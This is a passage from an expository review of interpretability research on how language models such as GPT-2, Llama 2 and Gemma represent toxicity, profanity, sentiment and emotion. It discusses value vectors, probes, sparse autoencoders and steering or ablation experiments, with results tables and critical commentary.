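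Random sampling protects this result from the cherry-picking that Millidge and Black suspected in other published examples of neurons. The summed output of a whole layer was much harder to interpret. Excluding common words and punctuation, only 12 percent of its top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern.

### Less toxicity by promoting polite words

Geva and colleagues also found that a word usually becomes the model's top choice because a few neurons strongly raise its score, and seldom because neurons lower the scores of other words. They reasoned that they could make GPT-2 medium less toxic by turning on harmless neurons, without looking for the toxic ones. They searched the word lists for terms like "safe" and "thank", picked ten vectors in under five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3. These vectors promoted thanks, apologies and words such as "peaceful", "respectful" and "accountability".

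They then gave the model 1,225 text openings from a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw very toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each continuation for six attributes, including toxicity and profanity. A continuation that scored above 0.5 for an attribute counted as having it.

| Method | Toxic | Profane | Threatening | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
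| No change | 58.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 27.9% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten random vectors with harmless top words | 52.7% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 32.0% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| Banned-word filter | 46.9% | 32.3% | 16.3% | not given |

Self-debiasing lowers the probability of words that become more likely when a prompt encourages toxic text. It disturbed the model's predictions less than the hand-picked vectors did, but it also removed less toxicity.

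The hand-picked vectors reduced profanity and toxicity by 47 percent each and threats by 63 percent, so they don't isolate swearing. The word filter, which bans a list of words, reduced profane continuations by 38 percent but left threats almost unchanged, so GPT-2 can evidently produce threats without those words.

The vectors in the third row are a rough control. Most value vectors probably have harmless top words, so picking ten of these is similar to picking ten at random. They reduced toxicity by only 10 percent, so the choice of words matters. But the experiment doesn't show where GPT-2 stores its swear words. Each continuation was only 20 tokens long, so filling it with thanks and apologies leaves little room for abuse.

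### A probe for toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the toxic vectors themselves, in GPT-2 medium and in Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. (Andrew Lee, the first author, is not the Lee of the survey on linear representations.)

Lee and colleagues began with 561,808 comments from the Jigsaw dataset, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. They averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens of each comment and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the average. The probe classified about 94 percent of held-out comments correctly, which may be only slightly better than always answering "non-toxic". That answer would have been right for 90 percent of the Jigsaw comments that another team used for a similar probe. Lee and colleagues don't give the proportion of non-toxic comments in their data.

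The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so words can be ranked by how closely they match it. The top of the list is almost entirely swear words and sexual insults. This may be partly because the probe uses the last layer, where the stream is about to be converted into scores for the next token, so a comment full of swearing leaves traces of the swear words the model predicted. A probe on a middle layer might depend more on hostility and less on vocabulary.

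GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, which gives it 98,304 value vectors. Lee and colleagues then ranked all of them by cosine similarity with the probe, kept the top 128, and projected those onto the vocabulary.

The paper lists the words promoted by seven of the vectors. Two promote mainly swear words and one promotes sexual terms. The other four contain hardly any profanity. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another "idiots" and "smug", and another "losers" and "filthy". The last promotes "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable", and could be mistaken for the negative end of a sentiment axis. So searching with the single label "toxic" found neurons for several kinds of language. The neurons separate swearing from condemnation better than the label does, but not completely, since the swear-word vector closest to the probe, neuron 770 in layer 19,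 also promotes "garbage" and "trash".

Another measurement supports searching the MLP layers. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts for which GPT-2's next token was the same swear word, and applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each stage. The largest increases in the word's probability all came from MLP layers.

Finally, Lee and colleagues stacked the 128 vectors into a matrix and applied SVD. The first singular vector promotes swear words and insults such as "losers". The second promotes sexual vocabulary, and the third promotes words for women's bodies and "girlfriends". Lee and colleagues attribute this gendered slant to the dataset and the model.

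SVD therefore separated sexual terms from the rest but grouped swearing with insults, which some individual neurons had kept apart. The likely reason is that all 128 vectors point partly the same way, because Lee and colleagues chose them that way. The strongest singular vector is then probably close to their average, as in Miyashita's unembedding matrices, and here that average would be another estimate of the probe.

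### Subtracting a vector while the model writes

To test whether these vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the last layer's residual stream during generation:

x → x − αd

Here d can be the probe, a value vector or a singular vector, and α sets the strength. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Their toxicity scores are between 0 and 1 and aren't comparable with Geva and colleagues' percentages.

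| What they subtracted | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | Llama 2 toxicity | Llama 2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.10 |
| Probe | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.256 | 6.52 |
| One value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.171 | 6.52 |
| First singular vector | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.246 | 6.50 |

Subtracting the probe cut GPT-2's toxicity by 46 percent, and subtracting neuron 770's value vector cut it by 33 percent. Perplexity rose by 7 to 9 percent because Lee and colleagues chose α to match the perplexity of a model fine-tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO reduced toxicity further while barely changing the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues also measured how many words GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared with the real continuations. That score hardly changed, but it was only 0.193 before the subtraction, so it probably wouldn't reveal subtle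 damage.

In the sample continuations, the subtraction changes GPT-2's top prediction after "Holy" from a swear word to "Cow", with "Grail" second. After "You are such a piece of", the top prediction changes from a swear word to "work", but the swear word is still second, and "piece of work" is also an insult.

These results are weaker evidence about the model's inner workings than they seem. Little or no computation follows the last layer, so the subtraction mostly lowers the scores of the words on d's list, like a soft version of the banned-word filter. The word list was already enough to predict that this would discourage swearing. A stronger test would be to switch off neuron 770 in layer 19, where it operates, so that the change passes through the later layers.

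Lee and colleagues also don't subtract a random vector of the same size for comparison, although it would be surprising if that removed a third or more of the toxicity while raising perplexity so little.

In Llama 2, the value vector closest to the probe promotes mostly mild swear words and fragments of them, while some other close vectors promote sexual terms. Subtracting the closest vector halved the toxicity score, whereas subtracting the probe reduced it by only 29 percent. The probe may be a poorer estimate in Llama 2, since its top words include odd ones such as the Dutch for "subject".

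In Llama 2, the top seven tokens of the first singular vector are nearly the same as those of the best value vector, but subtracting the singular vector removed only 31 percent of the toxicity at about the same perplexity. Two directions with almost identical top tokens can evidently have quite different effects, so a handful of top tokens isn't enough to predict a direction's effect.

### Toxic vectors that work in several languages

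Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, repeated the search in mGPT, a multilingual model with 196,608 MLP neurons. They trained the probe on English comments alone and took the 100 value vectors closest to it. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they then selected from these by activation. They gave the model English prompts that invite toxic continuations and kept only the neurons whose average activation was above zero over the next 20 tokens. Only 36 passed, so the other 64 vectors looked toxic but were not contributing in this way to the toxic text.

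Some of the 36 vectors promote words on one subject in several languages. One promotes sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages. This could partly reflect spelling, since "sex", "sexo" and "seks" look alike. But another promotes "girls", the Swedish "kvinnor" and the Russian for "women", which have no spelling in common, so it must represent a meaning, at least roughly.

The same example shows how much the labels matter. Words for women and girls are neither profane nor hostile, but the vector ranks high, presumably because toxic English comments often concern women. Two other vectors that Li and colleagues display promote political words such as "propaganda", "corrupt" and "Obama". One of these also promotes "insult", "accusations" and "allegations", which describe hostile speech without being hostile.

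The neurons affect the output. Raising the activations of four of the sexual neurons made mGPT continue "I want to" with explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and damping all 36 neurons lowered average toxicity in 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. But none of the four vectors that Li and colleagues highlight is mainly a list of swear words, so the evidence for a shared multilingual representation is stronger for sexual and political subjects than for profanity.

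### How much could be luck

Among the best 128 of 98,304 vectors, some will match the probe well by chance. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the probe and a random direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1024, or about 0.03. Among 98,304 random directions, the best would reach about 0.14 and the 128th about 0.09. Lee and colleagues don't publish their similarity values, so readers can't check how far the real vectors exceed these chance values.

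The word lists are harder to explain as luck. Suppose a swear word scores five standard deviations above the average token along the probe. Along a random vector with a cosine of 0.14 to the probe, it would score only 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, on average. A word needs about 3.5 to enter the top ten of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens. One swear word might reach that by chance, but a whole list of them is very unlikely to, so GPT-2 almost certainly contains neurons that promote swear words.

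The selection limits what one can conclude about the whole set. Thousands of value vectors have some theme, and the ranking favours those whose theme appears in toxic comments. Lee and colleagues print seven of the 128 and don't say how many of the rest are readable. They got similar results with other cut-offs, but 128 isn't a count of the toxic neurons in GPT-2, and the ranking may miss some neurons that promote swearing.

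A bigger problem is that the probe can only find what the labels describe, so a probe trained on toxicity labels finds a mixture of swearing, hatred and threats, weighted by how common each is in the comments. The same 98,304 vectors could be ranked with a probe trained to predict only swearing, on comments where swearing and hostility vary independently. If neuron 770 stayed near the top and the neuron for "disgrace" and "coward" fell well down the ranking, that would be much better evidence of a profanity feature than the toxicity ranking.

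### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons mix several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate them by learning a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list h of feature strengths, and a decoder uses them to rebuild x:

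h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The function σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which encourages the network to use few features at a time. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can project that direction onto the vocabulary.

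Unlike SVD, an SAE can find more directions than the stream has dimensions, and they needn't be perpendicular. A widely used SAE for the smallest GPT-2 has 24,576 features for a stream of 768 numbers. It learns from the model's activations on ordinary web text, so its features are directions in those activations and don't have to match any neuron. Training needs no labels either, and people or other language models try to describe each feature afterwards.

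### Swear words and words about swearing

Neuronpedia, a public website, lists these features with their automatic labels and the tokens that each promotes. One feature in GPT-2's layer 0 has the label "profanity and oaths". The words it promotes most are "swearing" and "cursing", followed by "yelling". People use these words to talk about profanity, but the words themselves are not profane. A good test of a "profanity" feature is whether it promotes swear words or words about swearing, a distinction similar to the one philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it.

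| Feature in GPT-2 small | What it promotes most | Swear words themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, no. 8384 | "swearing", "cursing", "yelling" | no |
| Layer 0, no. 22701 | endings that complete one common swear word | yes |
| Layer 2, no. 16645 | "swear", "oath", "sworn", "vow" | no |
| Layer 2, no. 10139 | "prof" and endings such as "-essor" | no |
| Another layer 2 feature | swear words and insults | yes |
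| Layer 6, no. 19172 | "kidding", "idiot", several swear words | partly |
| Layer 8, no. 197 | fragments that complete swear words | yes |
| A layer 10 feature | swear words, "idiot", "dude" | yes |

Other features promote the swear words themselves, in early and late layers. These features separate swear words from ordinary vocabulary, but not from insults and slurs. The layer 10 list is the clearest, with mostly strong swear words, but it includes "idiot", which is an insult rather than a taboo word. The layer 8 list includes a fragment that can complete a racial slur.

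The layer 0 features have to be interpreted differently from the others because they describe the stream before the first layer has run, when it contains only the current token's embedding and its position. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a direction close to the embedding of "swearing" automatically gives "swearing" a high score as the next word. Feature 8384 probably just responds to "swearing" and similar words. It can't depend on whether anyone in the text is being rude, because the stream doesn't yet contain any information from other tokens.

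The automatic labels are also unreliable. Neuronpedia labels the feature that promotes "prof" and "-essor" as "words related to profanity or inappropriate language". GPT-3.5 wrote that label, apparently because "professor" and "profanity" share their first four letters. GPT-4o-mini's label for the same feature was "professional or profane contexts". The feature that promotes "oath" and "vow" also has a profanity label, although it covers swearing to tell the truth. Counting GPT-2's profanity features by their labels would wrongly include both.

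According to GPT-4o-mini's description on Neuronpedia, the layer 6 feature responds to heavy profanity, particularly one swear word that people often use for emphasis. But the word it promotes most is "kidding", which often follows that swear word in an exasperated question. The feature seems to respond to earlier swearing and help predict what comes next. A vocabulary projection alone would miss this, because it shows only what a feature promotes, not what activates it.

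Three kinds of sentence would help to separate these cases: one that swears, one that quotes a swear word (a film board objecting to "damn", say), and one that reports swearing without using a swear word, such as "He swore at the referee for ten minutes". A feature for profane vocabulary should respond to the first two, and a feature for the topic of swearing should respond to the last two. Only a feature for the speaker's own swearing would respond to the first alone, and this is the feature to look for when trying to control a model's tone.

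### Choosing features with a list of bad words

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) chose SAE features for reducing toxicity in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model and noted which features responded most strongly or to the most tokens. They then discarded features whose Neuronpedia explanations were irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer. Requiring both a response to these terms and a suitable explanation protects against mistakes like the "professor" label.

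Setting the chosen features to zero lowered the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither model became less fluent. DPO reduced toxicity more in both models, so either these features account for only part of the toxic output, or other features produce it when these are removed.

The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. A larger SAE for GPT-2's layer 8, with 49,152 features, has a feature whose word list closely resembles that of the layer 8 feature in the table. According to Neuronpedia, it fires on 0.009 percent of tokens, compared with 0.051 percent for the feature in the smaller dictionary. A single feature in the smaller dictionary may split into several narrower features in the larger one, each covering some of the swearing. Goyal and colleagues found that this splitting made wider SAEs less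 useful for reducing toxicity.

Their list of terms mixes swear words with derogatory ones, so the features found with it may respond to either. An easy improvement would be to use separate lists of swear words that insult nobody and clean insults such as "coward" and "idiot". If the same features responded to both lists, GPT-2's "profanity" features would be better described as features for abusive language.

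## Measuring sentiment and emotion in activations

Researchers have mostly studied sentiment in activations rather than weights. Almost none of them measure swearing separately, so their results apply to sentiment, valence and emotion but not to profanity.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, described a single number inside a language model that varied with the tone of a review. Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text from start to finish and carries a memory as it goes. The memory had 4,096 units. The model learned to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels.

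Radford and colleagues then ran the model on labelled reviews, recorded its memory at the end of each one, and trained a classifier on the recorded values with an L1 penalty, which discourages a classifier from relying on many units. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself. A threshold on this unit's value classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that this one unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

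They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The tone usually matched the setting, but one review written at −1 begins "Great little item."

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained classifiers with and without the neuron to check how much it contributed. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes | Product reviews | IMDB |
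|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Without the neuron, accuracy fell by less than one point on three datasets and rose slightly on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, most of which predicted the Stanford labels better than the sentiment neuron alone. Using 100 units is an advantage over using one, but the result still contradicts the idea that nearly all the information was in a single unit. Many units carried overlapping information about sentiment, so a classifier could do without any particular one.

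Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier but left it in the LSTM language model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the LSTM needed it to predict or generate text.

They also found that the classifier depended heavily on the end of a text. When they added "Wonderful" to every Stanford test sentence, accuracy fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. A classifier that used the average memory over the whole sentence stayed at about 89 percent, although it was less accurate than the original on unaltered short reviews. So where researchers record the activations can matter as much as which units they choose.

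### Pleasant and unpleasant words in GPT-2

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, tested whether GPT-2's vectors agree with people about which words are pleasant. They used lists of words that people had rated for pleasantness, the longest with 13,915 words. For the vector w of each word, they computed:

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) − mean of cos(w, b)) / σ

Here a runs over 25 pleasant words, b runs over 25 unpleasant words, and σ is the standard deviation of all 50 cosines. These scores were then correlated with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that plotting the scores against the ratings gives a perfectly straight, rising line.

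For 399 words, each placed in the sentence "This is WORD", the correlation in the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 was only 0.32. The correlation was low because eight of each vector's 768 numbers accounted for more than 80 percent of its length, so they dominated every cosine, whatever the word meant. Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the average vector and removed the eight strongest principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and the correlation rose to 0.76. In layer 8, removing only two components gave 0.87.

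The top layer therefore contained information about pleasantness, but stronger variation in the eight components hid it. These components predicted whether the next word was a noun slightly better than the rest of the vector did. A method that looks for the strongest direction in GPT-2's top layer would probably find grammar before sentiment, much as the first singular vector of a weight matrix often reflects word frequency.

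Wolfe and Caliskan also put words in sentences of the opposite tone, such as an unpleasant word after "It is very pleasant to think of". This made almost no difference to the correlation with the ratings in layer 8, but by layer 11 the correlation was 0.55 in the mismatched sentences and 0.76 in the neutral one. The vector at a word's position in a late layer thus reflects both the word and the words before it.

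Correlations were lower for words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. On the longest list, the best correlation for these words was 0.46, in layer 8, while single-token words already reached 0.70 at the start of the model. This could matter for a study of swearing, since GPT-2 splits some swear words into several tokens.

### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. Let P be the set of positive prompts, N the set of negative ones, and a the recorded vector for a prompt. Tigges and colleagues obtained a direction d from these vectors in five ways.

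The simplest is the difference between the average positive and the average negative vector:

d = (1/|P|) Σ a_p − (1/|N|) Σ a_n

Two-means clustering ignores the labels. It divides the vectors into two groups so that they lie as close as possible to the centres c₀ and c₁ of their groups, and takes the line between the centres:

d = c₁ − c₀

Logistic regression looks for weights w that predict the label, then scales them to length one:

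Pr(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · a)), d = w / ‖w‖

Principal component analysis (PCA) also ignores the labels. It picks the unit vector along which the recorded vectors differ most from their average ā:

d = the unit vector that maximises Σ (d · (a − ā))²

The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), is the only one that uses the model's output. It takes a positive and a negative prompt and exchanges their values along d:

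a_p → a_p − (a_p · d) d + (a_n · d) d

The model then finishes its computation with the altered vector. DAS adjusts d by gradient descent to maximize this exchange's effect on the relative probabilities of positive and negative next words.

The template makes sentiment much easier to find with clustering and PCA, because the prompts differ only in words chosen for their tone. Sentiment is harder to find this way in ordinary text, which also varies in subject, length and much else. In *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) to classify the sentiment of tweets, then clustered its activations into two groups. The groups matched the sentiment labels only 50 to 57 percent of the time in the first nine layers, but about 80 percent of the time in the last. Sentiment apparently became the largest difference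 between tweets only near the end of a network trained to detect it. A probe trained with labels might still have found sentiment in the earlier layers.

### How closely the directions agree

In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with about 0.02 or less between these directions and a random one. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five methods approximate one underlying direction. The published version of their study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds other models, in which the agreement between directions varies more. It includes no PCA result for Qwen or Gemma.

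| Model | Lowest cosine between two methods | Highest | DAS and difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| StableLM-3B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

All these values are far above chance, but a cosine of 0.73 still corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, and a cosine of 0.30 to 73 degrees.

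Some of the agreement follows from the mathematics. If logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and the two sets are the same size, its first training step moves w exactly along the difference of means. With only 60 examples, w may never move far from that direction, so we can learn little about the model from the cosine of 0.99 between the two methods' directions. If clustering put every adjective in the right group, its direction would also equal the difference of means. The cosine between those two directions is 0.83 in GPT-2 and 0.50 in StableLM, so clustering presumably put some adjectives in the wrong group.

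The comparison with DAS is more informative because DAS depends on what the model does next. The DAS direction has cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.87 with the directions from the other four methods in GPT-2, but only 0.51 to 0.63 in Gemma (with three methods) and 0.30 to 0.69 in StableLM. The evidence for a single direction is therefore good in GPT-2 and Pythia, and weaker in the other models.

### From sixty adjectives to ordinary text

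To test whether directions learned from 60 film adjectives also work on other text, Tigges and colleagues projected tokens from a large collection of web text onto their directions in GPT-2's first layer. They split the range of values into 20 equal intervals, sampled 20 tokens from each, and asked GPT-4 to label each token as positive, neutral or negative in its context. With the top and bottom 0.1 percent of values as thresholds, the direction found by clustering sorted tokens into positive and negative with 78 percent accuracy, and the one found by logistic regression did so with up to 89 percent accuracy.

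This accuracy applies only to about one token in 500, because the thresholds exclude the large middle of the range, where most tokens are neutral. People checked GPT-4's labels only briefly. The published version reports 81 to 91 percent for GPT-2 and the same five figures for Pythia-2.8B, so one set may be a copying error.

The first layer also contains little beyond the token, so the test measures the tone of words more than of sentences. Tigges and colleagues illustrate the direction with phrases that express no opinion, about cancer, migraines and patients in remission. In early layers, "valence direction" is probably a more accurate name than "sentiment direction".

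In deeper layers, a word's sentiment reading depends on its context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the word "doubt" reads as negative in GPT-2's first layers and positive later, while "like" changes from positive to negative. Tigges and colleagues built 27 such examples and compared the readings at layers 1 and 10. The sign flipped in 78 percent of cases with the PCA direction, 96 percent with clustering and with DAS, and all cases with logistic regression. A fixed list of good and bad words could not produce these flips. The model has to bring information about "don't" to the position of "like" and change the value there.

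The direction also carried over from adjectives to verbs and, less reliably, to adverbs. Tigges and colleagues found that clusters fitted to adjectives sorted unseen verbs perfectly in layers 1 to 11 of GPT-2 small. For adverbs, in sentences like "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination", accuracy was 50 percent at the start of the model, reached 84 percent in layer 6, and then fell. In GPT-2 medium it peaked at 95 percent in layer 11 of 24. These peak figures are somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen afterwards, but both peaks are near the middle of the model, where one would expect a more abstract representation than in the embeddings. In Pythia-2.8B, the middle layers even gave plausible readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, though that example was not scored.

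### A main axis among emotions

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) applies the same ideas to many emotions at once, using SVD on activations instead of weights. The researchers made a synthetic set of sentences rewritten to express different emotions, recorded the model's hidden states, and found that a low-dimensional space captured the differences. The paper reports that this space is stable across layers and carries over to eight datasets of real text in five languages, where linear probes performed well. SVD of weight matrices had mostly produced topics, but here the researchers chose sentences that varied in emotion, so SVD could find emotion.

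van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, examined how the emotions are arranged relative to one another. They repeated part of an Anthropic study of 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine short stories for every emotion, in which characters feel the emotion but the text doesn't name it. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens of the nine stories to get a vector u for each emotion. They then removed the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which 40 neutral stories varied:

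v = u − Σ (u · p_k) p_k

They applied PCA to the 171 resulting vectors and compared each emotion's position on the first component with human valence ratings. The highest correlation was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Valence ratings therefore account for about 58 percent (0.76²) of the variation along the first component in Apertus and 69 percent (0.83²) in Gemma. PCA does not use the valence ratings, so this is good evidence that the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions is prominent in both models. That prominence may partly reflect the plots of the stories, however, since a story about a cheerful person probably contains pleasant events.

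The peak correlations also don't show how differently the two models changed across their layers. In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero until about halfway through the network and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked before the middle and, with the stories that Apertus had written, fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42. Yet the overall arrangement of the 171 vectors changed little between Gemma's layers. Some other difference between the stories may have become larger than valence, which would move valence from the first component to a later one. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only the first component with valence, so their correlation would not detect valence in a later component.

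They also found that the valence directions from different layers often pointed different ways. When Apertus read its own stories, the cosine between any two layers' directions was at most 0.49 in absolute value. A direction measured in one layer may therefore mean little in another. This is also a concern for the negation test in GPT-2, which assumes that readings from layers 1 and 10 are comparable.

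### One axis or several

PCA shows that the models distinguish emotions by more than valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) analyses 171 emotion vectors in a base Gemma model, meaning one without further training as an assistant. The first component corresponds to valence, running from "miserable" and "terrified" to "happy" and "optimistic", and accounts for 26.7 percent of the variation. The next two account for 13.4 and 11.6 percent. Since this is a base model, the valence axis can't be a product of training a chatbot to sound friendly.

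Arousal, which separates excitement from calm, is harder to find. It is spread over the second and third components, which PCA separates poorly because they are almost equally strong. SVD has the same problem with singular vectors of similar strength. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the second component's correlation with arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. The peak correlation for valence changed much less between the two sets of stories.

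Models that process both images and text show the same imbalance between valence and arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of emotion vectors from different models and kinds of input. The first component's correlation with valence ranged from 0.47 to 0.98, with a median of 0.90. Fourteen sets exceeded 0.8 for valence, but only four did for arousal. However, each set contained only six emotions, and with six points, a correlation of about 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twenty.

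Small sets of examples can make a valence axis look cleaner than it is. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.951 between the first component of seven emotional framings and a positive–negative axis. That axis was built from five of the same seven vectors, so some agreement was inevitable. The vectors for "approval" and "urgency" were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.957, which is hard to explain if the vectors mainly represent pleasantness.

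*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a circle of emotions like the one psychologists draw, with joy opposite sadness and excited states separated from calm ones. The researchers found the two axes by asking the model to rate 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then fitting directions to its ratings. The paper acknowledges that this procedure favours axes that agree with the ratings, although it doesn't guarantee a circle. Emotion words left out of the fitting would be a better test.

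Even the line from good to bad has two possible descriptions. It could be one axis with two ends, or the difference between a "positive" direction and a separate "negative" one. Tigges and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are equivalent if the model also has a direction x for words with any strong tone. If y is the sentiment direction, then

p = x + y and n = x − y

give a positive and a negative direction, and one can recover x and y from p and n just as easily. With x as the first coordinate and y as the second, "superb" might be at (1, 1), "dreadful" at (1, −1) and "table" at (0, 0). A swear word used for emphasis could score high on x and near zero on y, because it strengthens praise as readily as complaint. Projecting "damn" in "damn good" and "damn awful" onto both directions would test this.

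### Information that the model may not use

Canby and colleagues worry that a model may not use the information a probe detects, and this concern applies to most of these results. The weakest evidence is accuracy on the examples used for training. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so some direction will almost always separate 60 vectors perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing on new words, as Tigges and colleagues did, rules out such accidental separation. It shows that the activations contain a real regularity, but the later layers still might not use it.

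Suppose a model represents tone along two perpendicular axes, A and B. Positive text has the value 1 on both and negative text has −1 on both, but the later layers use only A. Probes along either axis would be perfectly accurate, and the difference of means would lie halfway between the axes, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. More labelled text would not show which axis the later layers use, because the two always agree. Swapping the values of a positive and a negative text would reverse the tone of the model's output if done along A but change nothing if done along B.

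## Removing or swapping a sentiment direction

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change an activation along it and let the model finish its computation. In ablation, they delete the activation's value along the direction. In directional patching, they replace that value with the one from another text. If the model relies on the direction for sentiment, ablation should make it worse at classifying reviews, and patching in the value from a negative review should make it classify a positive review as negative.

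### How ablation and patching work

For an activation h and a direction v of length one, ablation computes:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Subtracting (h · v) v from an activation h removes its component along the unit vector v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Directional patching then adds (g · v) v, where g is the activation from a second text. Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes this same swap while searching for a sentiment direction.

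Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8), and a positive review gives h = (2, 1). Then h · v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose value along v is 0. If a negative review gives g = (−1, −0.5), its value along v is −1, and patching produces (0.8, −0.6) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4). The model then continues with the negative review's value along v and the rest of the positive review's activation.

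Zero isn't always a neutral value. If ordinary texts have values between 4 and 6 along v, setting the value to zero produces an activation unlike those the model normally processes, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Researchers sometimes use the average value instead. Patching uses a value from a real text, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of h.

If researchers ablate a direction in only one layer, later layers may write the same information back into the residual stream, so many experiments ablate it in every layer and at every token.

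### Swapping the tone of a film review

Tigges and colleagues patched sentiment directions in Pythia-1.4b, an open model. They fitted the directions to template sentences about films, then tested them on the same template with new adjectives and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labelled sentences and phrases from film reviews. From the treebank, they discarded the 17 percent of phrases that the model misclassified, then matched positive and negative phrases with the same number of tokens to make 460 pairs. For each pair, they swapped the values along the direction in a single layer and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word.

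| How they found the direction | Toy reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped | Shift in the score gap, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output (DAS) | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Two-means clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

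The random direction did almost nothing, so even the PCA direction has a real effect on the output. The share of flipped reviews understates that effect, because a review counts as flipped only if the model changes its answer, and moving the score gap by a fifth or a quarter often isn't enough to change it.

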